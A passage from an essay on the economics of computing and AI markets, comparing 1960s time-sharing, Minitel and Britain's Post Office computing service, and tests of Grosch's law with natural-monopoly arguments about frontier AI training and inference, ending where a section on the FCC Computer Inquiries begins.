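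Copying also raises the question of who will pay for the next frontier model. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, argues that open weights discourage this investment. Stout replies that customers will keep paying if frontier models are worth more, and that if they stop, they have judged the premium too high. He points to Linux, a free operating system that took over many functions of commercial ones. Investment in computing continued because companies made money from other products built around Linux.

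This reply leaves out timing. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and stays ahead for ten months has to earn $100 million a month above its running costs to recover the money during its lead. If rivals catch up in four months, it has to earn $250 million a month. Customers could value the better model highly and still not pay that much in so short a time. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because its contributors could improve it a little at a time, while a new frontier model usually requires spending a lot of money before anyone knows how good it will be.

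Irwin's tests also favour competition less in frontier AI than they did in time-sharing. Customers have substitutes, as they did in 1967, but sending a request across a continent now costs almost nothing, so model developers do not face the rising line costs that argued against one national computer company. The result on capital is mixed, because a newcomer can rent chips from a cloud company, as a time-sharing firm leased its computer, but cannot recover the money spent on a failed training run. Supporters of competition therefore have to rely more on rivals catching up, and less on costs that would keep any one company small.

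Today's supporters of competition disagree most about the inputs to AI development. Regulators have worried that large cloud companies will use their investments in AI developers to extend their power from computing into models, a strategy known as monopoly leverage. Barnett (2026) criticises early intervention on these grounds as "precrime antitrust" and regards most of the partnerships as a sensible division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and machines and developers supply expertise. Developers typically have such arrangements with several cloud companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to impose unfavourable terms. The case for a fair-access rule was much stronger in 1967, when a time-sharing company usually had to rely on a single telephone company.

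The Civitas Institute, drawing on the history of the telegraph and of pharmaceuticals, warns that market consolidation and badly designed regulation can protect incumbents equally well. Irwin's position is closer to this warning than to a general preference for leaving companies alone. He opposed utility regulation of computing because he saw real alternatives for customers and easy entry for new firms, but he supported intervention on telephone lines, where there was neither. A cloud company that was the only practical source of computing for a group of AI developers would be in much the same position as AT&T, even if the market for models remained competitive.

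## The case for public provision and the states that tried it

A government that worries about private control of computing can build or fund the service itself. Congress created the US National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study how new machines were changing work. In 1966 the commission received a recommendation for at least one federal information network. The proposal allowed for private networks too, so it was closer to a public option than to a state monopoly.

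Supporters of public electricity had already made most of the case for public provision. A public supplier can serve places that private companies find unprofitable. It also gives the government a "yardstick", as Franklin Roosevelt put it in the 1930s, for judging private prices. To set prices, a regulator has to rely largely on the company's accounts, but a government with its own computers would know from its bills what an hour of time-sharing cost.

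Irwin called the federal network politically "a hopeless scheme", though he no longer considered it unthinkable. The privacy objections to the National Data Center suggest part of the difficulty, because a federal network would also have stored the private files of businesses and households. Federal funding for one was a less strange idea, because the Defense Department was already paying for Project MAC.

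### Kemeny's national network

John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College and had helped create its time-sharing system, made a fuller case in his book *Man and the Computer* (1972). He wanted a national network that people would use from home. According to a review of the book (Turner, 1973), a home terminal could cost as little by 1990 as a black-and-white television did in the early 1970s, and nine mainframe computers could serve the whole country. People would get news, education, shopping and entertainment through the terminal, and would no longer need to crowd into cities to do business.

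A private company would struggle to start such a network. Few households will pay for a terminal while there are few services to use on it, and few companies will create services while households have no terminals. Someone has to cover the losses until both groups have grown, and a government can do that with public money.

Kemeny did not want the state to run everything, however. According to another review, Creative Computing's *Man and the Computer* (1976), he proposed a "federally subsidized private agency" to develop computer systems for the public. Necessary Facts (2012), a blog hostile to Kemeny's politics, reports that he also wanted private companies to offer time-sharing and databases, to counter a possible government monopoly over information. Private suppliers would have partly met the privacy objection, since people who distrusted the subsidised network could have kept their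 files elsewhere.

The weakest part of the plan was its forecast of computer prices and speeds. *Kemeny's Crystal Ball* (Michaelides, 2004) quotes Kemeny's prediction that computers would be ten times as fast by 1990, and reports that 25 years after he made it they were 2,250 times as fast. At a steady rate, that is an improvement of about 36 percent a year, which would have made computers roughly 260 times as fast by 1990. If all of that improvement had gone into lower prices, a household in 1990 could have rented the equivalent of a 1972 computer that rented for $30,000 a month for about $115 a month, and would have had little reason to share a processor.

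Drew (1973), in *Review of John G. Kemeny's Man and the Computer*, complained that Kemeny concentrated on what time-sharing might do and neglected other kinds of computer system. The criticism proved important because a government that had followed the 1972 plan and built nine large centers would have committed itself to big shared machines shortly before small ones became cheap.

Even with cheap computers, though, people needed a network to get information that someone else kept. According to Turner's review, the hard technical problems were in transmitting, storing and retrieving information. That was work for telephone companies and post offices, which the state already ran in Britain and France.

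### Britain's National Data Processing Service

The British Post Office was still a government department when the Post Office (Data Processing Service) Act 1967 allowed it to sell computing to outside customers. It set up the National Data Processing Service to do so. In April 1968 Ian Lloyd, a member of Parliament, asked how the Post Office would coordinate the computing it was going to provide to the public and to other nationalised industries. Joseph Slater replied for the government that the service would coordinate only by having different customers use the same installations and by encouraging them to use common programs where practicable (Hansard, 1968).

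This plan was modest compared with Kemeny's. Any private bureau could also put several customers on one machine and spare each the cost of writing its own payroll program. The service did win substantial work, including the system that handled air cargo at London's Heathrow airport in the early 1970s.

Unlike any private bureau, the Post Office also had the telephone network. It set the terms on which competing bureaus rented lines, so it had both a reason and an opportunity to favour its own computing business. Irwin's solution for the United States was competition in computing with fair access to lines. That would have been awkward to apply to a public body that sold computing and lines together.

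The National Archives' catalogue entry *Post Office* lists a file on the "future of the National Data Processing Service" that officials kept from 1970 to 1972, so they were reviewing the service within about five years of the law that created it. Commercial trouble could have prompted the review, or simply the Post Office's change in 1969 from a department into a public corporation. Neither the review nor the Heathrow contract establishes whether the service covered its costs.

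### How Minitel worked

France entered the business later and in a different way. In a 1978 report on the computerisation of society, Simon Nora and Alain Minc advised President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that telephones and computers could be a new source of growth. The state telephone administration was already rebuilding a very poor network. According to *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the share of French homes with a telephone rose from 74 percent in 1981 to 95 percent in 1989. The administration, which later became France Télécom, opened an information service called Télétel to the public in 1983. Most people called it Minitel, after the terminal.

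A session worked as follows:

1. The telephone company supplied the terminal free of charge. The University of Florida's *Teletel/Minitel* describes early models with a fold-up keyboard, a small screen, and a modem that received 1,200 bits per second and sent 75. At that speed a full screen of text took about eight seconds to arrive.
2. The user dialled a short number, such as 3615 for many consumer services, over the ordinary telephone line. An access point connected the call to Transpac, a national network for carrying data.
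3. Transpac took the user's requests to a server, a computer outside the telephone company's control. A bank, newspaper, shop or small start-up created the service and was legally responsible for its content.
4. The access system timed the connection and charged according to the number dialled. In the early to mid-1990s an hour cost 21.90 francs on 3614, between about 50 and 75 francs on 3615, and more than 500 francs on the number for the most expensive professional databases.
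5. The charge appeared on the user's telephone bill. France Télécom collected the money, kept part of it and paid the rest to the service provider.

The billing system was called the Kiosque, after the newsstands on French streets. Users did not need a subscription or a password, and providers did not have to collect small debts from customers. In 1996 France Télécom's own Kiosque revenue was 3.2 billion francs and total Télétel sales were 6.3 billion, so the company seems to have kept about half, although one figure may include tax that the other excludes.

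These terms let a company start an information service for as little as 100,000 francs, or just under $20,000 at mid-1990s exchange rates. If it charged 75 francs an hour and received half, it recovered that sum, before tax and running costs, after about 2,700 hours of use. The average call in 1991 lasted a little over five minutes, so that was about 30,000 calls, or one for every 200 terminals in the country.

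The telephone company itself created one important service, an electronic directory that covered 24 million subscribers by 1989. The directory gave almost everyone a reason to use the terminal, even before there was much else to do on it. It accounted for nearly a fifth of all traffic in the mid-1990s.

| October of | Terminals | Services | Users | Hours of use a year, without the directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
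| 1985 | 1.9 million | 1,889 | – | – |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | – | 52 million |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | – | 70 million |
| 1991 | 6.0 million | 17,297 | – | 83 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 14.5 million | 90 million |
| 1995 | 6.4 million | 25,100 | 16 million | 84 million |
| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 17 million | 83 million |

Between 1985 and 1989 the number of Minitel terminals rose 2.7-fold and the number of services 6.6-fold. Supporters of a public subsidy would hope for this pattern, in which the state pays for terminals and private companies respond by offering services. Most people used the system lightly, and in 1997 the average user spent about five hours on it, excluding directory searches. Even so, *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) points out that more people had access to Minitel than to the largest American online service of the 1980s,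 although France had a much smaller population.

### How much the design explains

Britain's data processing service sold computing directly to organisations from the late 1960s. In the 1980s, France's Minitel offered information, shopping and conversation to households. France ran the network and the billing, and left nearly all the services to others. The two projects were too different for a simple comparison to show that this division of roles explains Minitel's success.

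Prestel, which the British Post Office opened in 1979, is a closer match because it also sent pages of text over telephone lines to a screen in the home. The OECD explains that in Britain and Germany, the national telephone company hosted all the services on its own computer. *Minitel* (Fox, 2022), which summarizes a history by Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, treats this as the central contrast with Minitel. Minitel kept the terminal and the network under central control but separated them from the services, much as Apple later did with the iPhone and its App Store. Prestel never reached 100,000 subscribers.

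The best evidence that the separation mattered is how people used Minitel. A 1986 study, cited in a review of Mailland and Driscoll's book in Inference, found that chat services, many of them sexual, took up 70 percent of connection time in May and June of that year. Private companies had found a demand that public planners had not anticipated and probably would not have served if they had chosen the services themselves. Politicians disliked the result. Gérard Longuet, the telecommunications minister, complained that the state had taken the investment risk so that a few chat companies could get rich. France Télécom responded with a code of conduct and different rates, and began promoting business services.

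Other differences between Minitel and Prestel could explain much of the gap in numbers. Prestel's customers had to pay for their equipment, whereas France supplied about 5 million terminals free between 1983 and 1991. France also had the directory, and no other state invested as heavily in such a system.

Greece, Israel, Switzerland and a few others adopted France's Télétel standard without the measures France had used to bring in users and services together, and use in those countries remained small. The OECD also blames the very French character of the services, so the comparison is only a rough test, but it suggests that an open design needed free terminals, or something similar, to get started. In France, the free terminals brought in an audience, and the open design then let thousands of companies look for ways to use the system.

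The design also affected how well each system could survive cheap personal computers. A business that sells processing, whether public or private, loses its customers when they can buy adequate machines of their own. If the British service suffered from this in later years, its difficulties would be weak evidence about whether governments can run computer companies. Minitel's customers were paying to reach other people and other people's information, which a personal computer could not provide by itself. Many of them used a personal computer to connect to Minitel. The number of circuit boards and similar add-ons that let a computer act as a Minitel terminal rose from 390,000 in 1993 to about 1.3 million in 1996.

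One option for a public AI programme is to copy the French division of labour, with the government running the data centers and billing and outside developers supplying the models. The comparison holds for applications, which a small company can build cheaply on an existing model, but not for frontier models. Thousands of French companies could afford the 100,000 francs needed to start a service, while very few companies anywhere can afford to train a frontier model, however good the state's network is.

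### Who paid for the terminals

France Télécom paid for much of Minitel with income from telephone calls. Because it had no competitors, it could subsidize the new network this way and set prices to attract users before trying to cover costs. Thomas Housel and William Davidson, whose 1991 article the OECD study draws on, thought the project would never have existed without this subsidy.

In 1989, a government inspector reported that Minitel was not breaking even, and whether the money was well spent became a public argument. Paul Quilès, the minister responsible, replied that the state should judge the system over the long run and by the income it generated elsewhere in the economy. He estimated that it added about 5 billion francs in value in 1988, including the revenue of Transpac, the extra revenue of companies that made terminals and software, and the additional sales tax.

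This calculation overstates the benefits. When the state buys terminals to give away, the manufacturer's revenue is largely the state's own spending, and counting it as a benefit makes an expensive program look better than a cheap one. Quilès's stronger argument was that profit is a poor measure of services such as distance education or help for people with disabilities. A public project can be worthwhile at a loss, but its supporters then need another measure of what people gained, such as time saved or the number of people who could do something they previously could not.

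One of Minitel's original goals was to avoid dividing France into people with access to information and people without it. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* states that by the end of the 1980s every adult could use the network from home, from work or from a public terminal on the street. Nearly every household with a telephone helped to fund the system, but people with higher incomes, more education and better jobs were far more likely to have a terminal and use it. Users paid by the minute, and when France Télécom asked people in 1994 why they did not use Minitel at home, two-thirds said it cost too much.

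### The cost of staying with Minitel

The Kiosque had attracted many services, but its per-minute billing later discouraged good ones. At one franc a minute, a travel service that found the right train in two minutes earned two francs to share with France Télécom, while one that took six minutes earned six. Customers might eventually abandon the slower service, but until then its owner had little reason to improve it. Internet access in France also carried hourly charges in 1997, but many website owners earned their money from advertising and did not gain from keeping people waiting.

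The equipment was aging too. Minitel's typical screen was black and white, users could not save what they read, and pages had no links to click. France Télécom had to decide for everyone when to upgrade, and each upgrade was a huge purchase, whereas on the internet many separate companies could improve their own parts at any time. In the late 1990s, France Télécom planned a new terminal that would also reach the internet, at 2,000 to 3,000 francs for a home model. Replacing all of the roughly 6 million existing terminals free of charge would have cost about 12 to 18 billion francs, or about four to six years of its Kiosque revenue, and the company decided to charge for the new ones.

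France Télécom also had older businesses to protect. The OECD observes that the lack of a proper electronic mail service on Télétel shielded the post and the telephone from a serious competitor. Louis Roncin, who led the service providers' trade association, said that most French service companies also wanted to preserve Télétel because it sheltered them from the faster competition on the internet.

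In August 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel "could end up hindering the development of new and promising applications". France was behind in home computers. Between 1990 and 1995 the share of homes with a computer rose from 15 to 25.5 percent in the United States, but only from 11 to 14.3 percent in France. Households that could already bank and buy train tickets on a free terminal would have had less reason to spend thousands of francs on a computer.

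Minitel probably doesn't fully explain France's lag. In 1995 only 14 percent of homes in Italy and 12 percent in Spain had a computer, even though neither country had a network with anything like Minitel's reach. Income, language and the price of computers may have held back all three countries. France had also started behind the United States in 1990. The case that Minitel slowed the move to the internet is stronger for the companies that ran services on it. They had a profitable business to lose by moving, and more than half of those that France Télécom surveyed said their Minitel know-how was of no use on the internet.

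Minitel declined slowly. History of Information's *The Minitel* cites a France Télécom estimate that 25 million people were using the network at the end of 1999, when nearly 9 million terminals and personal computers could connect to it. In early 2009 it still handled about 10 million connections a month. France Télécom closed it on 30 June 2012, almost 15 years after Jospin asked for a gradual move to the internet.

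## Does one large supplier win on cost?

The case for a single computer supplier depended heavily on Grosch's law, the rule that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost. Under this rule, a $6 million machine is 16 times as powerful as a $1.5 million machine, so it provides four times the power of four smaller machines bought for the same money. If real computers followed this rule, a company that kept the largest machine busy could charge far less than its rivals and still make a profit.

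### Where Grosch's law came from

Herbert Grosch published the rule in 1953, in a passage quoted in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025). He wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while the new big machines could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Under his rule, a faster machine brought "added economy only as the square root of the increase in speed". The figures fit the rule if a person with a desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour, at a cost of $4. The big machine then cost 100 times as much per hour and worked 10,000 times as fast.

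Grosch recalled in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that he plotted his first few points in 1949 or 1950, for log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and early computers such as ENIAC. A chart of such different equipment mixes the effect of size with the effect of better technology. Newer equipment was cheaper per calculation because technology had improved, which does not help a buyer choose between one large computer and several small ones made in the same year.

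In the 1960s, Kenneth Knight compared computers introduced in the same year. According to Lee Selwyn's MIT thesis *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), Knight found that computing power rose in proportion to cost raised to an exponent of about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work. Doubling the price of a computer therefore bought nearly six times the power for scientific work and nearly nine times for commercial work, compared with four times under Grosch's law. A later analysis of Knight's data in The Shape of Code is less favourable to the law. A single estimate for all the years is close to Grosch's law, but separate estimates for individual years are not.

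These comparisons also used prices, because there were no reliable figures on what computers cost to design and build. A manufacturer could have produced the pattern by setting its prices that way. Selwyn acknowledged this possibility but gave it little weight because there were by then a fairly large number of manufacturers. It deserves more weight if sales were concentrated, and History of Computer Communications reports that IBM made between 69 and 80 percent of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967, while its nearest rival had about 5 percent. IBM could probably choose how much extra to charge for a larger machine, and a time-sharing company that depended on those prices could have lost its advantage whenever IBM changed them.

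### Selwyn's two tests

Selwyn first asked whether the other costs of running a computer cancelled the savings on the machine. A large installation needs more operators, programmers, air conditioning and punched cards. He analysed 1,039 computer installations in the US government and related total operating expenses, *X*, to the rent of the equipment, *R*:

ln *X* = 1.90 + 0.766 ln *R*

Under this equation, doubling the rent raises total expenses by about 70 percent. If the doubled rent also buys four times the computing power, as under Grosch's law, the full cost of each calculation falls by 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for rent alone. The smallest installations paid an average of about $1,400 a month in rent and spent $8,200 in total, about six times the rent. The largest paid $268,000 and spent $484,000, less than twice the rent.

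The equation fits the data almost perfectly, partly because Selwyn fitted it to the averages of eight size groups, which hide large differences between installations of similar size. His result is good evidence that the cost of staff and supplies did not cancel the advantage of a big machine, but he relies on Grosch's law for the claim that the machine itself was cheaper per calculation.

Most installed computers were still fairly small. Either their owners were wasting money, or large machines had drawbacks missing from these accounts. To find out, Selwyn adapted a method from the economist George Stigler, who reasoned that if firms of a certain size keep gaining market share in a competitive industry, that size must be efficient. Computers were changing too quickly for a comparison over time, so Selwyn compared 119 manufacturing industries at a single point in time, using records of nearly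 10,000 computers.

If factories in one industry are twice as large as those in another and need twice as much computing, their computers should on average be twice as powerful when there are no economies of scale. With economies of scale, the smaller factories will already have bought bigger machines than they need, because those machines cost less per calculation, so the difference in computer power between the industries will be smaller. Selwyn found that industries whose establishments were twice as large on average had computers only about 35 percent more powerful. He concluded that users were behaving as if large machines had a significant cost advantage.

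This result could also have come from companies that met their growing needs by adding more machines of the same size, because Selwyn measured the average power of individual computers. Under Grosch's law, one larger machine would have given those companies more computing power for the same money. The structure of the industries also explained only about 40 percent of the variation in computer size.

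Selwyn's results favoured large machines, but he did not conclude that computing should be a regulated utility. An efficient electric generator could serve a city of a million people or more, which was a reason to let only one company build there. For computers, he could say only that the most efficient size was at least as large as the largest machine then available. He thought utility regulation would make sense if that size far exceeded any single user's needs and if sharing did not cost more than it saved.

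Sharing a computer required extra spending and used some of the machine's power. Selwyn reported that the software for one major time-sharing system might cost as much as $6 million to write, and that the extra hardware could cost more than the basic processor. In the example at the start of this section, the large machine has four times the power of the four small ones combined. If supervising many users takes half of its power, the advantage falls to two to one, and if it takes three-quarters, the advantage disappears. Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services*, a buyer's guide from December 1972, described the computational efficiency of many systems as "very low".

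### The law in the 1980s

Phillip Ein-Dor returned to the question in 1985, when buyers could choose among supercomputers, mainframes, minicomputers and personal computers. In *Grosch's law re-revisited*, he found that the law seemed to hold among computers of the same class but not between classes. A large mainframe might be better value than a small one without being better value than a room full of minicomputers. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, a reply, found that the law no longer applied even among minicomputers.

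Haim Mendelson went further in 1987, concluding in *Economies of scale in computing* that computers had constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought twice the power. Four $1.5 million machines would then together be as powerful as one $6 million machine. A letter, *Grosch's Law*, objected that Mendelson had started from a model with constant returns, which made his conclusion "a mere tautology".

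The usual statistical method can find economies of scale where none exist. Suppose that cost rises in direct proportion to power, but that benchmarks measure power imperfectly. In a group of similar computers, measurement error might account for half of the variation in measured power. A standard regression of the logarithm of cost on the logarithm of measured power would then give half the true slope, so cost would appear to rise only with the square root of power, as Grosch's law states. Across all classes of computer, the real differences in power are so large that the same errors hardly matter. Measurement error could therefore make the law appear within classes but not across them, as in Ein-Dor's results. The Shape of Code notes that several papers criticised later tests of the law for problems of this kind.

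Researchers never settled the dispute about machines of the same class, and the public data from those years are probably too sparse to settle it now. But the comparison between classes mattered more to a would-be computer utility, and neither Ein-Dor nor Mendelson found that buying a very large computer was a reliable way to undercut someone who bought many small ones.

### The rise and decline of commercial time-sharing

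Commercial time-sharing began in 1965 and had sales of about $70 million in 1968, according to an estimate by Irwin that Werbach cites. Analysts expected sales of more than $1 billion in 1973, which would have required growth of about 70 percent a year. Western Union, the telegraph company, announced in 1965 that it planned to become a national information utility.

Actual growth was slower but still fast. Datapro put revenue at $20 million in 1966, $400 million in 1971 and $540 million in 1972, including remote batch processing, in which customers sent whole jobs over the line and waited for the results. It expected about $1.4 billion in 1975. At a steady rate, that would have taken the industry past $1 billion in 1974, only a year later than the earlier forecast, although the earlier estimate may have covered a narrower set of services. (History of Computer Communications gives a figure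 of $20 million for 1968, which may really be the one for 1966.)

The industry also had a severe shakeout. Investors had poured money into technology companies in 1967 and 1968, but then interest rates rose, share prices fell, and new capital became very hard to find. An earlier edition of the same Datapro guide, from December 1970, reported that nearly half of the almost 200 time-sharing companies in business a year before had merged, closed or stopped offering the service. A study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, described in Time, found that 42 percent of 102 software and computer service companies had lost money in 1969. It predicted that 20 firms might soon take most of the revenue then divided among 2,500.

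Datapro blamed this shakeout on the shortage of capital and the companies' misdirected technical and sales efforts, not on economies of scale, which could have had the same effect by letting large firms undercut small ones. Small businesses rarely employed anyone who could write programs, and time-sharing companies had been slow to offer ready-made programs for payroll and billing. More than 100 US and Canadian companies survived, and by 1972 many of them were making a profit.

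General Electric was the largest supplier, and its managers believed they had about 40 percent of the market. The company had invested more than $150 million. Its "supercenter" in Cleveland contained nearly 100 interconnected processors and communications controllers rather than one giant computer, and customers in more than 250 North American cities could reach it with a local call. A large company could spread the cost of such a network over many customers, which was probably a bigger advantage than any it gained from Grosch's law. But a rival could build a network too, as Tymshare did by leasing more than 40,000 miles of telephone lines.

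Sales kept growing after the shakeout. Datamation (1980) reported that Tymshare alone had revenue of $193 million in 1979, well over twice Irwin's estimate for the whole industry in 1968. Histories that go straight from the crash of 1969 to the personal computer therefore leave out most of the industry's life. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete.

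Time-sharing may even have reduced demand for computers. In an appendix to their article, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz estimate that annual computer shipments grew by about 20 percent a year before 1965 and by about 11 percent a year from then until 1978, after allowing for changes in prices and national income. Companies that rented time on someone else's machine might have put off buying their own. The researchers say the timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because growth could have slowed for other reasons as the market matured.

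Veterans of the time-sharing industry discussed its end in the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009). Ann Hardy of Tymshare said that "Grosch's law was repealed," meaning that larger computers no longer provided more computing per dollar. Mike Wyman of Interactive Data Corporation recalled that the industry first lost business to minicomputers, because a department could buy one and run its own work. Nick Rawlings of National CSS thought that personal computer software took the rest, since nobody would pay even $5 an hour for a spreadsheet they could run on a desktop machine. At that rate, a personal computer costing, say, $3,000 would have paid for itself after 600 hours. Rawlings said the decline became steep in the mid-1980s, while others put the end late in the decade.

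Interactive Data survived because its customers wanted its financial databases, which they could not reproduce on their own machines. If regulators in 1968 had given an ordinary time-sharing company an exclusive 20-year franchise to exploit its cost advantage, that advantage would have disappeared well before the franchise ended.

### The natural monopoly test for AI models

Written formally, with *C*(*q*) as the cost of producing an amount *q*, the condition for natural monopoly is that

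*C*(*q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) + … + *C*(*q*ₙ)

for every way of dividing *q* among two or more firms. An AI developer has to spend a fixed amount *F* to train a model and then an amount *c* on each task that the model performs for a customer. Its total cost is *F* + *cq*, so its average cost per task is

*F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs 10 cents. A developer that serves 1 billion tasks has an average cost of $1.10 per task. The average falls to 20 cents at 10 billion tasks and to 11 cents at 100 billion. If two developers divide the market, they pay for training twice and each task still costs 10 cents, so one developer always has the lower total cost. Vipra and Korinek's case for natural monopoly is based on this saving. Tejas Narechania, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), had made a similar argument about machine-learning services, which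 can also improve as they collect data from their users.

Under these assumptions, however, any product with a fixed cost passes the test, including a novel or a video game. The amount that duplication adds to the price is what matters for policy. For AI models, that amount depends heavily on how soon a developer has to spend *F* again. The table assumes a market of 2 billion tasks a month and shows the average cost per task, in cents, when one, two or four developers divide the market equally.

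| Time before a model needs replacing | One developer | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12.1 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| 12 months | 14.2 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| 6 months | 18.3 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| 3 months | 26.7 | 43.3 | 76.7 |

If a model lasts two years, having four developers instead of one raises the cost of a task by about half. If it lasts three months, the cost almost triples. Rapid replacement therefore strengthens the argument that competition wastes money on training.

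But having to replace models often also makes a monopoly harder to keep. If a developer has to train a model only once, it has already spent the money by the time a rival appears. It can then cut its price almost to the 10 cents it costs to run each task, and the rival stays away because it cannot expect to recover its own $1 billion. If every model needs replacing after six months, the established developer and the newcomer both have to spend $1 billion on the next one. The established developer still has customers, revenue and experience, but last year's spending no longer lowers its costs.

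The same figures show roughly how many developers a market can support. If the price is *p* and customers buy *Q* tasks during a model's useful life, the number of developers that can recover their training costs is at most

*n* = (*p* – *c*)*Q* / *F*

At a price of 30 cents and a useful life of six months, the 12 billion tasks leave $2.4 billion to pay for training, which is enough for two developers. If demand grows fivefold, there is enough for 12. If training costs rise to $10 billion while demand stays the same, 30 cents is too little to support even one. The number of developers the industry can support in the future thus depends less on the size of training costs than on whether they grow faster than the use of AI.

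### What the evidence from 2026 supports

No developer had a secure lead in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon, Google's newest model, was third and performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. A monopolist would have little reason to offer customers similar performance at so much lower a cost.

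So far, these results count against the prediction that one company would soon be left at the frontier. They are weaker evidence about costs, because several developers can stay in business for years while investors pay for duplicated training. Similarly, almost 200 time-sharing companies existed in 1969 because investors were eager to fund them, and nearly half were gone a year later. Model rankings also don't measure share of sales, since a company can fall to second place in a test and keep most of its customers.

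Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon's Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on the company's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. If Opus costs $2 per task and Ergo 20 cents, Ergo saves $1.80 on each task but fails 20 more times in every hundred, so it is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs less than $9 to fix. A mistake that a programmer notices at once may cost less than that, but one that reaches customers can easily cost more.

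The Chinese open-weight models are stronger competitors. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. The best open models still trail the leaders by some months, so the leader has a temporary monopoly on the hardest tasks, which it must renew with each new model. A power company, by contrast, may be its customers' only supplier for decades.

### Training and inference

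Training is where scale is most likely to favour a few firms. Time-sharing companies had no expense quite like it. They bought or rented their computers from manufacturers, which spread the cost of designing them over all the buyers. The nearest equivalents were the programs that managed a shared system and the networks that connected its customers, and more than 100 companies paid for these or found ways around them. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the survival of many time-sharing companies in 1972 does not mean that a similar number of frontier developers could survive today.

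Inference is much more like time-sharing. If a server costs $100 an hour and can complete 1,000 tasks in that time, each task costs 10 cents when the server is full and 20 cents when it is half empty. A supplier therefore needs enough customers to keep its equipment busy, but a company with 10,000 full servers has about the same cost per task as one with ten. The larger company can still gain by buying in bulk and by combining customers who are busy at different times. The Shape of Code attributes the economies of scale in today's large computer systems to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines. These savings favour big cloud companies over small ones, but there is room for several big ones.

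With a closed model, customers cannot benefit from this difference, because the developer decides who may run it. With an open-weight model, any company with suitable computers can sell inference without paying for training, and competition between hosts can push the price down toward the cost of running the model. If a model that fits on an office computer becomes good enough for routine work, some customers could run it themselves and leave the central suppliers for the same reason that spreadsheet users left time-sharing.

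## How the US regulator divided computing from communications

While economists were still measuring the cost advantage of large computers, the FCC had to decide who could sell computing over telephone lines, and under what rules. It did so in three proceedings, now called the Computer Inquiries, with decisions in 1971, 1980 and 1986. The FCC regulated communications but not computing, so it had to distinguish between the two. Congress later wrote a version of that distinction into law, and a US court was still applying it to internet service in 2025.

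### The 1956 settlements

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 over its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The government suspected that Western Electric charged AT&T's telephone companies too much for equipment, which helped AT&T justify higher profits. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications.

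IBM accepted a consent decree in the same year. In 1957 it moved its data-processing bureau into a separate subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation, according to *The Unraveling, Part 2* (2019), a history of the telephone industry. Werbach adds that IBM also stayed in the business itself by having customers bring their data to an IBM center, process it there and pay for the computer time, so that IBM was not formally selling them a processing service.

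Under its decree, AT&T could sell time-sharing only if the FCC classified it as communications, but that classification would force every small time-sharing company to become a regulated carrier. Classifying it as data processing would leave the small companies unregulated and keep AT&T out of the market.

The lawsuit also influenced Strassburg, the FCC's common carrier chief. He had concluded that nobody could tell whether Western Electric's prices were fair, because AT&T bought nearly all the country's telephone equipment and there was no other market for comparison. *The Unraveling, Part 2* traces much of his later advice to this experience. He came to believe that AT&T needed competitors before the FCC could regulate it properly.

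### Bunker-Ramo's messages

In 1964 Bunker-Ramo, a defense contractor, bought a company whose Telequote service had supplied share prices to brokers over telephone lines since 1928. By then a broker could look up a price on a small screen connected to a distant computer. Bunker-Ramo's next version, Telequote IV, would also let brokers in different offices send each other orders to buy and sell. The central computer would store each order until another computer collected it for the receiving broker.

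AT&T and Western Union refused to supply the lines. They argued that passing messages between customers was a communications service, which only a regulated carrier could sell. Their tariffs also banned customers from reselling the use of a line. Bunker-Ramo replied that it was selling data processing, and that messages between brokers would account for only about 2 percent of the traffic. Western Union then introduced a nearly identical service, SICOM. Bunker-Ramo complained to the FCC that Western Union was giving its own service the lines it had refused to a competitor.

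Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Werbach writes that AT&T and Bunker-Ramo negotiated a settlement and that Bunker-Ramo withdrew Telequote IV before the FCC could rule. Samet (1978), in *Computers and Communications*, also reports the withdrawal and the lack of a ruling. But History of Computer Communications reports that the fight wore Bunker-Ramo down and that it introduced a modified service in February 1966. It also quotes another history in which the carriers "prevailed". These accounts are compatible if the modified service left out the disputed messages, which seems likely. Bunker-Ramo did not get the service it had planned, and the next company in its position had no ruling to rely on.

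### The first inquiry

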